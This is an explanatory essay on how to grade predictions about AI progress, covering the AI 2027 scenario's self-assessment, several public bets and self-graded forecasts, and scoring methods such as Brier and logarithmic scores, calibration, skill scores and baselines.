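The medians also lacked a clear condition. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, admitted that it had never been clear about whether its dates accounted for governments slowing AI down. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. Its forecasts now describe what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If governments halt the largest projects in 2027, a grader should treat these newer forecasts as void because their condition failed, but nobody can say with confidence how to treat the 2025 forecasts.

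Individual events in the story need even more care to grade. Lifland pointed out that if some very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely next month will write a story without any strange events. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. The story therefore includes specific events that its authors thought improbable. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that AI systems develop in the story. If real systems develop other goals, the forecast has not failed, since he considered that outcome at least 80% likely.

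### "Smarter than any single human"

In March 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" the following year. The deadline is clear enough, and "probably" suggests a probability above 50%, but it is hard to judge what counts as "smarter".

By the end of 2025, chatbots could answer questions on more subjects than any living person. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also reached the gold-medal standard at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, though several of the teenage contestants scored higher. Musk was arguably right if he meant that no one person could match AI's breadth, but wrong if he meant that AI would beat the best person at each kind of thinking. The second reading seems closer to what most listeners would have understood, so a grader could reasonably mark the prediction false while noting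 the other reading. Marking it true on the more generous reading would reward vagueness.

It's easier to agree on what a prediction means before its deadline, when nobody knows which interpretation would make it come true. Anthropic told the American government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research tried to restate this prediction precisely and set out what someone who believed it should expect to see in the months beforehand. Readers could then check progress against that timetable instead of waiting for 2027 and arguing about what counts as a Nobel-level machine. But if progress falls behind the timetable, Anthropic can say that it expected a late burst, which isn't absurd if AI systems help to build their successors. A missed early checkpoint can therefore make a prediction look less likely, but it can rarely refute it.

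### Tests that change or break

A forecaster can choose a precise test that is later discontinued. In December 2023 OpenAI published a framework that rated its models' dangers in four areas, including persuasion, on a scale from low to critical. Someone could sensibly have forecast in 2024 that an OpenAI model would reach "high" for persuasion by the end of 2025. But OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, so there was no longer a rating to check the forecast against. OpenAI said it would deal with the problem by other means, such as its rules for users.

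Voiding the forecast seems fairest, as long as the grader reports how many forecasts they voided, since they could otherwise change the score greatly by quietly voiding awkward ones. Marking it false because no model received the rating would give sceptics credit for an administrative decision. Substituting a laboratory study of persuasion would keep the subject but let the grader choose a study that gives the answer they prefer.

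A test can also stay in use but turn out to be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real faults in published software. An AI system tries to repair each one, and automatic tests check the repair. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who repaired every fault correctly could therefore score as low as 84%.

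OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. A forecast that named a score on this benchmark still resolves as written, since the forecaster chose the test. But near the top of the scale, a success or miss by a few points is weak evidence of how well the forecaster judged what AI could do.

Other tests stop being useful because AI systems become too capable for them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a *time horizon*, the length of task that a system can complete with a given reliability, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot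 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added far longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Anyone forecasting "METR's time horizon" now has to specify which set of tasks they mean, because a system could look years ahead on programming and far behind on judgment.

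### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would be able to handle complicated scenes by 1 June 2025. Programs at the time could draw a fox and an astronaut, but they often mixed up which was holding the other and which was wearing lipstick. The bet named five such scenes, including a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if a program, given ten attempts at each scene, got every detail right at least once for three of the five.

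These terms are much better than those of most AI predictions. They include a deadline, exact wording for the requests, a number of attempts and a passing score, but no judge to decide whether a picture was right in every detail.

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won, in a post called *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. His evidence came from Imagen, a Google program that few people could use. Google didn't want it to draw people, so the requests were for robots instead. Alexander counted three scenes as correct. Many readers disagreed about the details, and it was unclear whether a robot farmer satisfied a request for a farmer. Vitor didn't accept that he had lost, and the bet stayed open.

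Alexander returned to the bet in July 2025 with *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. A newer OpenAI model had drawn all five scenes correctly, and Vitor conceded. The result was so far above the passing score that they agreed without needing the missing judge.

The final verdict matched the one Alexander had announced three years earlier, but the dispute still mattered because people used the bet as evidence about the speed of progress. If a program meets a three-year target in three months, the forecaster was probably much too cautious, which we couldn't conclude from knowing only that it met the target at some point within the three years.

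### The same predictions, marked twice

Alexander and Vitor were at least on opposite sides, whereas Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions. He made them about 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and graded them in a 2010 essay. He counted 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong. He added the first two groups together to get a score of 86%.

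Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the same chapter into about 170 statements and recruited volunteers to grade them on a five-step scale from true to false. In the results he published in 2013, the volunteers judged only around half of the statements to be true or weakly true.

Differences in method explain some of the gap, so vanity need not explain all of it. Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two of the deadline. He and Armstrong also divided the text into different numbers of predictions, and a sentence that makes one easy claim and one hard claim can count as one partial success or as one success and one failure. Many of the predictions said that some technology would be common, so Kurzweil could cite products that existed, while a volunteer could object that few people used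 them. There is much less room for this kind of disagreement about Kurzweil's prediction that people would create most text in 2009 by dictating to a computer, because they were still typing.

The volunteers had weaknesses too. They marked the predictions several years after 2009, so they had to remember or look up which products were common then. They knew Kurzweil's reputation, and some may have wanted to see him fail. But they had much less at stake than he did. When a forecaster's own mark is more than thirty points higher than the outsiders' mark, it makes sense to trust the outsiders more. When Armstrong organised a similar exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, the volunteers judged most of them wrong.

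### Grading the first year of AI 2027

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is also a self-assessment, but it shows enough of the grading for other people to see where choices were made. It uses a *pace* multiplier, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. It covers 15 numerical predictions, and the main results varied widely.

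| Subject | The scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest single training run |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | A growing speed-up during 2025 | The estimate for late 2025 was about where the scenario had started |

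Grading even the simplest row requires choosing which score to count. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% when the scenario came out, and the scenario predicted a gain of 13 points. In the scenario's self-assessment, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 scored 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027*, by an outside grader, credited the same model with 80%, or 62% of the predicted gain. The difference probably arose because Anthropic has published two kinds of score, one for a single attempt and a higher one for a setup that makes several attempts and submits the best. The scenario didn't specify which kind it meant.

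The valuation is hard to grade for a different reason, which is that the result depends on when shares were sold. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April 2025, so the scenario allowed two months for a rise that took six, and the measured pace was a third of the predicted one. But OpenAI was private, and outsiders learned its value only when investors bought shares. A share sale in July instead of October would have doubled the measured pace without any change in AI.

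The overall result depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. Averaging within each subject first, and then across subjects, gives between 58% and 66%. The simple average is higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress had mostly kept up with the predictions.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the seven predictions about computing power each have a pace of 1 and the other eight, which cover four subjects, each have a pace of 0.55. The average over single predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.55) / 15 = 0.76. The average over the five subjects is (1 + 4 × 0.55) / 5 = 0.64. The averages differ only because the second gives each subject, rather than each prediction, equal weight.

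The authors preferred the average by subject and gave about 65% as their headline figure. They argued that they were most uncertain about how capable AI would be with a given amount of computing power, so predictions about the amount shouldn't make up nearly half the grade. This is a good argument, though it would have been more convincing if they had chosen the weights in April 2025. They also chose the less flattering number, so they probably didn't pick the method to look better.

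The hardest item to grade was METR's time horizon for programming tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, because the published graph of expected growth contained an error. Compared with the line on that graph, AI progressed at 0.66 times the predicted pace, or about a third slower. Compared with the curve the graph should have shown, a central one from the forecasting model, the pace was 1.04 times the prediction, or slightly faster.

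There are arguments for grading the published line and for grading the model's actual forecast. Readers saw the published line, and a forecaster who can replace it with the one he meant to publish can excuse any failure. But for judging whether the authors understood AI progress, their model matters more than a drawing mistake. A public grade should probably use the published line and report the other next to it. The problem will recur, since for a world on the scenario's schedule, the old model gives a time horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026, while the group's newer model gives about a year.

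The authors judged most of the scenario's unnumbered predictions to be on pace. They said some of these were easy. For example, their description of how companies train a model to follow a written set of rules was already true when they published it. Other predictions were partly wrong. They had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they put the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less.

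They calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, its 33 months of events would take about 51 months and end around the middle of 2029 instead of in December 2027. This is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates from nine months of evidence to more than four years.

### The grade moves

The first grade, published in February 2026, was about 65%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. AI had advanced since February, but the list of graded predictions had also changed. The update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing power predictions for late 2025, and it split one item about AI's effect on software research into two. Some of the dropped predictions were behind schedule and others were on pace, so it's hard to tell how much of the rise came from changing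 the list. Grading both the old and new lists in August would have separated the two effects.

The largest miss in August was the prediction of how prominent AI would be as a public issue. The AI Futures Project wondered whether it had chosen a poor test, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier but the survey it used showed no change. The test may have been poor, but the group was right to leave the failure in its results, because forecasters seldom look for faults in the tests they pass.

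*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged the scenario's prediction about Chinese AI more loosely. The scenario put the leading Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. The version of the update on the group's own site gives a measured gap of about seven months and another copy gives about four, yet both call the prediction basically right. Neither states a tolerance, so readers can't tell which gap would have counted as wrong. The update was stricter about the scenario's chapter on China's government uniting its AI companies in mid-2026, which it called more of a miss.

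METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right, this AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the closely related estimate of how much AI speeds up software research had lagged further behind the scenario than most of the group's other measures. Nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so a new estimate can turn one of the worst items in a grade into one of the best within three months.

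Other people judged the same autumn differently. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the scenario's curve with data from OpenAI and Google on AI's performance in their own staff's daily work. He found that AI could reliably handle only much shorter tasks than the curve implied, and that at OpenAI the gap had grown between June and October. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that expectations should move earlier, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

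The scenario can be ahead of schedule on one measure and behind on another without anyone having made a mistake. Naam's data are valuable because they come from messy work that people needed done, but they depend on which tasks the staff chose to give to AI. METR's estimate concerns the speed of AI research at a single company. Replacing either with one percentage for the whole scenario would be misleading.

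### Half marks and difficulty

Some forecasts will be only partly right, even after a grader has decided what happened. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades each one a year later as a hit, a partial or a miss. A partial is broadly right but fails a specific condition, such as when a different company does what was predicted.

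They have graded 69 predictions so far, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The overall score is 48% (33/69) if only hits count and 57% (39.5/69) if partials get half marks. The scoring method can also change how the years rank. On hits alone, the predictions from 2018 scored 38% and those from 2025 scored 20%. With half marks for partials, the 2025 predictions score slightly higher, 45% to 44%, because five of the ten were partials.

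The State of AI Report gives a reason for every verdict, so readers can disagree. It counts as a hit the prediction that a Chinese company would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, because the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place on a leaderboard for building websites. The report adds that this was not a general lead. The prediction required only one leaderboard, so the verdict is defensible, though many readers would have imagined a bigger achievement. The report gave only a partial to a prediction that a film made largely with AI would win major audience praise and spark a backlash. An AI short film won a public vote and a cinema chain then declined to show it after protests, but the report did not accept this as establishing broad praise.

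The State of AI Report holds its predictions to their deadlines. In 2018 it predicted that access to chip companies in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It marked the prediction a miss in 2019 and did not change that grade, even though chips were at the centre of the dispute by 2022.

This method gives an easy correct prediction the same credit as a hard one, so someone could score well by predicting each year that nothing unusual will happen. Arb, a research consultancy, tried to correct for this when it graded the predictions of science-fiction writers such as Isaac Asimov. It rated each prediction from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 means people already knew it and 5 means there was no trend to go on. Multiplying the two ratings gives a score from 0 to 10.

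*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) applied this scale to an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He wrote it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and described each year from 2022 to 2026. The grader found 35 predictions for the first three years. Adding up the yearly figures gives 19 right, nine ambiguous or near misses, and seven wrong. The post gives the last two totals as eight and six because of an addition error. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine predictions right for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024.

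The difficulty marks show which successes were impressive. The grader was especially impressed by Kokotajlo's estimate that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. A reader pointed out that xAI's Grok-2 had used about 3 × 10²⁵, which is close for a quantity that had been growing several-fold a year. One of the worst misses was a prediction that excitement about AI would begin to fade in 2024.

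The average score was 3.37, compared with 2.50 for Asimov. The grader warned that this comparison was unfair because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average. The post gives an average correctness of 1.43, but the yearly figures average (19 × 2 + 9) / 35, or 1.34. The grader had changed some marks after getting comments, which may explain the difference.

Because the scale multiplies accuracy by difficulty, a near miss on a prediction of the highest difficulty earns 1 × 5 = 5 points, while a correct prediction that matched expert consensus earns 2 × 2 = 4. A bold claim that fails completely earns zero, the same as a timid claim that fails. The scale therefore favours bold forecasters, which makes it suitable for finding original thinkers but much less suitable for choosing whose warnings to act on.

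Under the simpler method, *What 2026 Looks Like* scores 54% on hits alone and 67% with half marks, compared with 48% and 57% for the State of AI Report. This doesn't show that Kokotajlo is the better forecaster, because the two sets of predictions were produced differently. The State of AI Report published predictions intended for grading, while a reader extracted Kokotajlo's from a story after the fact. A prediction like "the hype is building" is also easier to get right than one about a named corporate takeover.

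The marks for difficulty should help with such comparisons, but hindsight affects them too. The grader spent about an hour on the task in 2025 and relied mostly on intuition. Chatbots had taken off by then, so a correct prediction about them could easily seem less difficult than it had been in 2021. To reduce this problem, one person could rate the difficulty using only documents from the time of the forecast, and another could decide whether the forecast came true.

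## How to score a forecast and what to compare it with

Marks such as hit, partial and miss don't reflect how confident a forecaster was. Someone who gave an event a 55% chance and someone who gave it 99% both get a hit if it happens. A *scoring rule* accounts for confidence by turning a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Forecasting sites mostly use one of two rules. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

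### The two rules and why they reward honesty

The *Brier score* is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the result. For N forecasts it is

(1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Some writers add the squared gap for "it won't happen" to the one for "it will", which doubles every score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the doubled version, so anyone comparing published Brier scores should check which version each source used.

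The *logarithmic score* depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the forecaster gave an event probability p, the penalty is −ln p if it happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. A forecast of 50% always gets a penalty of 0.69. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so sites that use this rule often don't accept forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

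Under both rules, forecasters expect to do best by stating what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster privately gives an event a probability of q but announces p. She expects a Brier penalty of (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, which comes to

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what she announces. The term before it is zero if she announces q and positive otherwise. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 for announcing 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%. Her expected logarithmic penalty, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also smallest when p = q, where its slope is zero.

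Statisticians call a rule with this property *strictly proper*. Some sensible-looking rules don't have it. If a grader used the plain gap between probability and result, without squaring it, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include a more general exercise in showing that, under this rule, anyone who thinks an event more likely than not should say it's certain. Counting how often forecasters were on the right side of 50% is only a little better, since they lose nothing by changing 51% to 99%.

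Proper scoring rules can't make forecasters honest if they care about something other than their score. A pundit who wants to be invited back on television may accept a bad score. So may a contestant who can win a prize only by finishing first among hundreds, because bold forecasts give a better chance of first place than sensible ones.

### Where the two rules disagree

Three years before AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters in a large forecasting tournament had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

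| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Domain experts (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.955 | 0.835 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 3.77 | 2.45 |

Both groups had terrible Brier scores, though the experts' was slightly better. Their logarithmic penalties are further apart. The experts had thought the event about 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had (8.6/2.3). This is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the result favours one forecast over the other. Its natural logarithm, 1.32, is the difference between the two logarithmic penalties.

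The rules can also rank the same two forecasters differently. Suppose each forecaster gives a single probability to all ten events, and nine of the events happen. The first says 99.9% each time and the second says 80%. Their Brier scores are 0.0998 and 0.100, so the overconfident forecaster is very slightly ahead. Their average logarithmic penalties are 0.69 and 0.36, which puts the second forecaster clearly ahead. The first gets almost the same penalty as someone who said 50% to everything, because he gave the one failure only a one-in-a-thousand chance. Saying 90% each time would have beaten both of them on either rule.

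The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score depends on who uses the forecasts. People often act once a probability passes some threshold. A picnicker might cancel if rain is more than 50% likely, while a dam operator might open the gates if there's a 1% chance of a flood. Gneiting and Raftery describe how scoring rules weight these thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, and the logarithmic score gives a threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which makes 1% count about 25 times as much as 50%. The logarithmic score therefore suits forecasts of rare disasters, where it matters a great deal whether the chance is 2% or 0.02%. But it can let one careless answer outweigh years of good ones. A grader can report both scores and, if they lead to different conclusions, look for the one or two forecasts responsible.

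### Calibration and telling events apart

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as she says they will, so that about 70% of the things she gives a 70% chance happen. Calibration is desirable, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who says "50%" every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

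The other ability is telling likely events from unlikely ones, which forecasters call *resolution* (confusingly, since the same word means deciding whether an event happened). The encyclopedia article *Scoring rule* explains that the average of any proper score splits into a part for calibration, a part for resolution and a part for how uncertain the events were to begin with. For the Brier score, the split is

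Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Suppose four people forecast the same 100 events, of which 50 happen. The first gives every event a 50% chance. The other three sort the events into the same two groups of 50, and 45 events in the "likely" group happen, compared with 5 in the "unlikely" group. These three differ only in the probabilities they assign to the two groups.

| What they said (likely / unlikely) | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
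|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The timid forecaster in the third row knows as much as the one in the second, and a reader who notices his timidity can correct for it by moving his probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. Nobody can do this for the first forecaster, because his probabilities don't vary. The last forecaster has a good Brier score but an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

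Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated person gives ten independent events a 70% chance each, there's a 15% chance that five or fewer of them happen. Most people known for their views on AI haven't made even ten comparable numerical forecasts.

For forecasts of a quantity, a grader can check where the true value fell in each forecaster's probability distribution. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about a tenth of the true values should fall in each tenth of the distribution. If true values bunch near the top, the forecasts were too low. A grader should run the test on each subject separately, because in Open Philanthropy's 2023 test of Metaculus forecasts about AI, errors in opposite directions cancelled out when all the questions were pooled.

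### Overconfidence before anything has happened

You can sometimes show that a group is overconfident without knowing any outcomes. About half of the roughly 30 questions in Carlini's AI questionnaire asked for 90% ranges. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) reviewed the responses long before he could grade any of them.

One question asked what share of the other participants the best AI system would have beaten in a well-known programming contest. Each respondent gave a range and claimed to be 90% sure that it contained the answer. Anyone who was unsure could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but the ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be.

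For example, suppose five people give the ranges 10–40, 30–60, 50–80, 70–95 and 85–99. No number lies inside more than two of these ranges, so at least three people will be wrong. If each person were right 90% of the time, the five together should average only one error for every two questions. The same check works for yes-or-no questions. If half of a group is 99% sure that something will happen and the other half is 99% sure that it won't, half of the group will be badly wrong.

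One such question isn't enough to show that a group is overconfident, because people who read the same news are surprised by the same events. Every member of a calibrated group could miss the same question out of ten and get the other nine right. Carlini's evidence is stronger because he found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and among those who thought it was a fad. If at most half of a group can be right on each question, its average hit rate can't be above 50%.

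The method can't show which respondents are overconfident, because someone with a narrow range in the right place may know more than the others. It also doesn't detect overconfidence that everybody shares. If all the respondents had answered "40% to 45%", their ranges would have overlapped perfectly and shown no sign of overconfidence until the result came in. Some of the scatter may also be carelessness, since the respondents were volunteers filling in a long web form with nothing at stake.

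Counting how many ranges contained the answer is a poor way to grade forecasts, because a range of 0% to 100% always gets full marks. Gneiting and Raftery propose an *interval score* that penalizes a range for being wide as well as for missing the answer. For a 90% range, the penalty is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the answer falls outside. If the answer to the contest question is 85%, a range of 60–90 gets a penalty of 30 points and a range of 0–100 gets 100. A range of 60–80 gets 20 points for its width and 100 for missing by five, and the total of 120 is worse than the penalty for 0–100.

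### Why a raw score means little

A Brier score of 0.08 would be very poor for predicting whether the sun will rise but extraordinarily good for predicting coin tosses. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they come from exactly the same set of situations. Otherwise, one forecaster may score better only because the questions were easier.

In the Metaculus tournament on AI that Open Philanthropy studied, the site's combined forecasts had an average logarithmic score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions of this type. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who spread the probability evenly over the whole range would score zero. Metaculus may be worse at forecasting AI than other things, but the AI questions may also have been harder, or have attracted less effort despite the prize money. The scores alone aren't enough to separate these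 explanations.

The cleanest way to compare two forecasters is to use only questions that both answered. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* does this with a head-to-head score. In September 2024, one forecasting bot ranked 40th among the bots in a tournament, but first when Metaculus compared each bot with a team of professional forecasters. One reason was a question about whether a pop song would win an award. The bot gave it a 1% chance, the typical bot gave it 62%, and the song won. This heavily hurt the bot's rank among the bots, but it didn't affect the comparison with the professionals because they hadn't answered that question. Metaculus attributed most of the difference in rank to noise. It also recommends choosing the scoring method before any results are in.

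Forecasters from different years can't answer the same questions, so graders sometimes try to adjust for difficulty. ForecastBench, a running test of how well AI models forecast, originally ranked everyone by plain Brier scores. This stopped working once people and models were answering different questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains. The institute now subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For questions that also appear on prediction sites, the estimate is the Brier score of the site's own price or crowd forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that in the institute's simulations, where each forecaster's true skill was known, adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

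Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that this is still an extrapolation, because superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems are answering others. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasting, but the objection is reasonable. The adjustment is fair only if beating the market is equally hard on easy and difficult questions, and Dominus found that forecasters do best relative to the market when the market is unsure. In this case the superforecasters' mix of questions happened to make almost no difference to their score. A grader comparing a 1970 forecaster with one from 2020 has no market price for either and would have to guess at the adjustment.

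### Skill scores

The usual way to allow for difficulty is to compare a forecaster with a simple rule on the same questions. The economist Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, pointed out that an average error measures the distance from an ideal of no error that nobody can reach, and that a more realistic yardstick has to allow for how hard the thing is to predict. For scores where lower is better and zero is perfect, the *skill score* is

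skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. On ForecastBench's 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.083 and the market has 0.100. Their skill score relative to the market is 1 − 0.083/0.100, or about 0.17.

Skill scores generally aren't proper, and on a single question the flaw can be severe. Suppose the baseline is 20%. If the event doesn't happen, the baseline's Brier score is only 0.04, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error. A forecaster who believes 50% would then maximise her expected skill by saying about 6%. The benefit of gaming the score this way shrinks towards zero as the number of independent questions grows, if the grader averages the scores first and divides once at the end. Subtracting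 the baseline's score instead of dividing by it avoids the problem.

Other attempts to make scores more readable run into similar trouble. Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced a Brier Index, which takes the square root of the Brier score and converts it to a scale where 100 is perfect. A reader noticed that for a single forecast this is just the plain gap between probability and result, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed that it had made an error, though it said that the rankings weren't affected. Changing the scale also moved its projected date for AI models to catch up with superforecasters from March to May 2027, without any change in the forecasts. (By July 2026 it thought that they had probably caught up already.)

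### Choosing a baseline

Four baselines are common. Each can be fair to the forecaster or can let in information that nobody had when the forecast was made.

| Baseline | What it predicts | How later knowledge gets in |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The latest value will stay the same, or what hasn't happened won't happen. | The grader uses a starting value that was published later. |
| Trend continuation | The recent rate of growth will continue. | The grader fits the trend to later data, or picks the type of curve after seeing the result. |
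| Base rate | The event is as likely as similar events have been in the past. | The grader counts the very events under test, or chooses what is "similar" afterwards. |
| Crowd of the day | Whatever a market, survey or forecasting site said at the time. | The crowd answered later than the forecaster did. |

A forecast of "no change" can be hard to beat, because most things that people ask about don't happen by the deadline. In the 2022 tournament with the Olympiad question, individual forecasters failed to beat it overall. Both groups of forecasters did beat it on the Olympiad question, where giving a gold medal a 0% chance would have earned the worst possible Brier score.

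Under this rule, the grader must still choose which starting value to use. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey whose median respondent expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, to be 88% at the end of 2025. The actual score was 80.9%, so the forecast missed by 7.1 points. The survey first gave the current score as 55%, then updated it some weeks later to 71.7% because of OpenAI's new o3 model. A forecast of "no change" misses by 25.9 points from the first starting value and by 9.2 from the second. With these errors in place of Brier scores, the median respondent's skill is 0.73 using the first value and 0.23 using the second.

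Extending a trend leaves more room for choice, because a quantity that went from 2 to 4 last year will reach 6 next year if it grows in a straight line and 8 if it doubles again. The same survey also asked about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which it gave as $4.7 billion. Many respondents reasoned that this would double or triple in a year. Tripling it gives $14.1 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion, so the median respondent did a little better than the tripling rule. But the $4.7 billion relied on an old figure for OpenAI, and later reports put the true starting value at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is closer to the result than the median forecast. Only the $14.1 billion baseline is fair to the respondents, because it uses the starting value they were given rather than one that became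 known afterwards.

Weather forecasters often use base rates. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of predicting the temperature in Seattle on 4 July from the record of past Fourths of July. Such forecasts are vague, but they are calibrated more or less automatically. AI has no comparable record. A grader who wants the base rate for "a machine masters a task that experts consider hard within five years" has to decide which tasks to count, and a list compiled today will probably include the famous successes. The safest base rate comes from a list compiled before the forecast. The worst option is to use the share of the graded predictions that came true, because nobody could have known that share when the predictions were made.

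A crowd forecast from the time is often the hardest benchmark to beat, since it already reflects trends, base rates and the news. It also shows what informed people thought, which answers the complaint that a forecaster should have known better. The crowd forecast must have the same date as the forecast being graded, but even careful projects get this wrong. ForecastBench shows its forecasters a market price from ten days before the forecast is due, but scores them against the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one a better score of 0.077. Dominus calculated that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and describes this as losing to the price they had been shown. But the calculation seems to use the newer price, so an entry that simply copied the price it was shown would also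 have scored slightly worse than the market.

For old forecasts about AI, a survey of researchers from the same year is usually the closest substitute for a crowd forecast. It would be fair to compare a 2016 prediction of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive with the AI Impacts survey from that year, but not with the 2023 survey, whose respondents had seven more years of evidence.

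### Grading a date that hasn't arrived

Many AI forecasts concern when something will happen, and a grader can start scoring them before it does. Suppose forecaster A gave a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and forecaster B gave it 40%. If the year ended without it, A had given that outcome 90% and B 60%, so the evidence favours A by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1. This is weak evidence, and someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour A by only 60% to 40%. If the milestone had arrived, the evidence would have favoured B by 0.4/0.1, or 4 to 1.

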